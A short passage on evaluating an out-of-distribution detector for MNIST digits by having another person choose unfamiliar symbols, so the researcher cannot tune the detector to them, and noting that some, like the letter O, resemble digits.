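A researcher working with digits could finish the detector and then ask someone else to choose unfamiliar symbols, written, scanned and centred the same way as MNIST. The researcher could not have adapted the detector to those symbols, even unintentionally. But the other person would still have to think of the symbols, and some, such as the letter O, would look exactly like a known digit.
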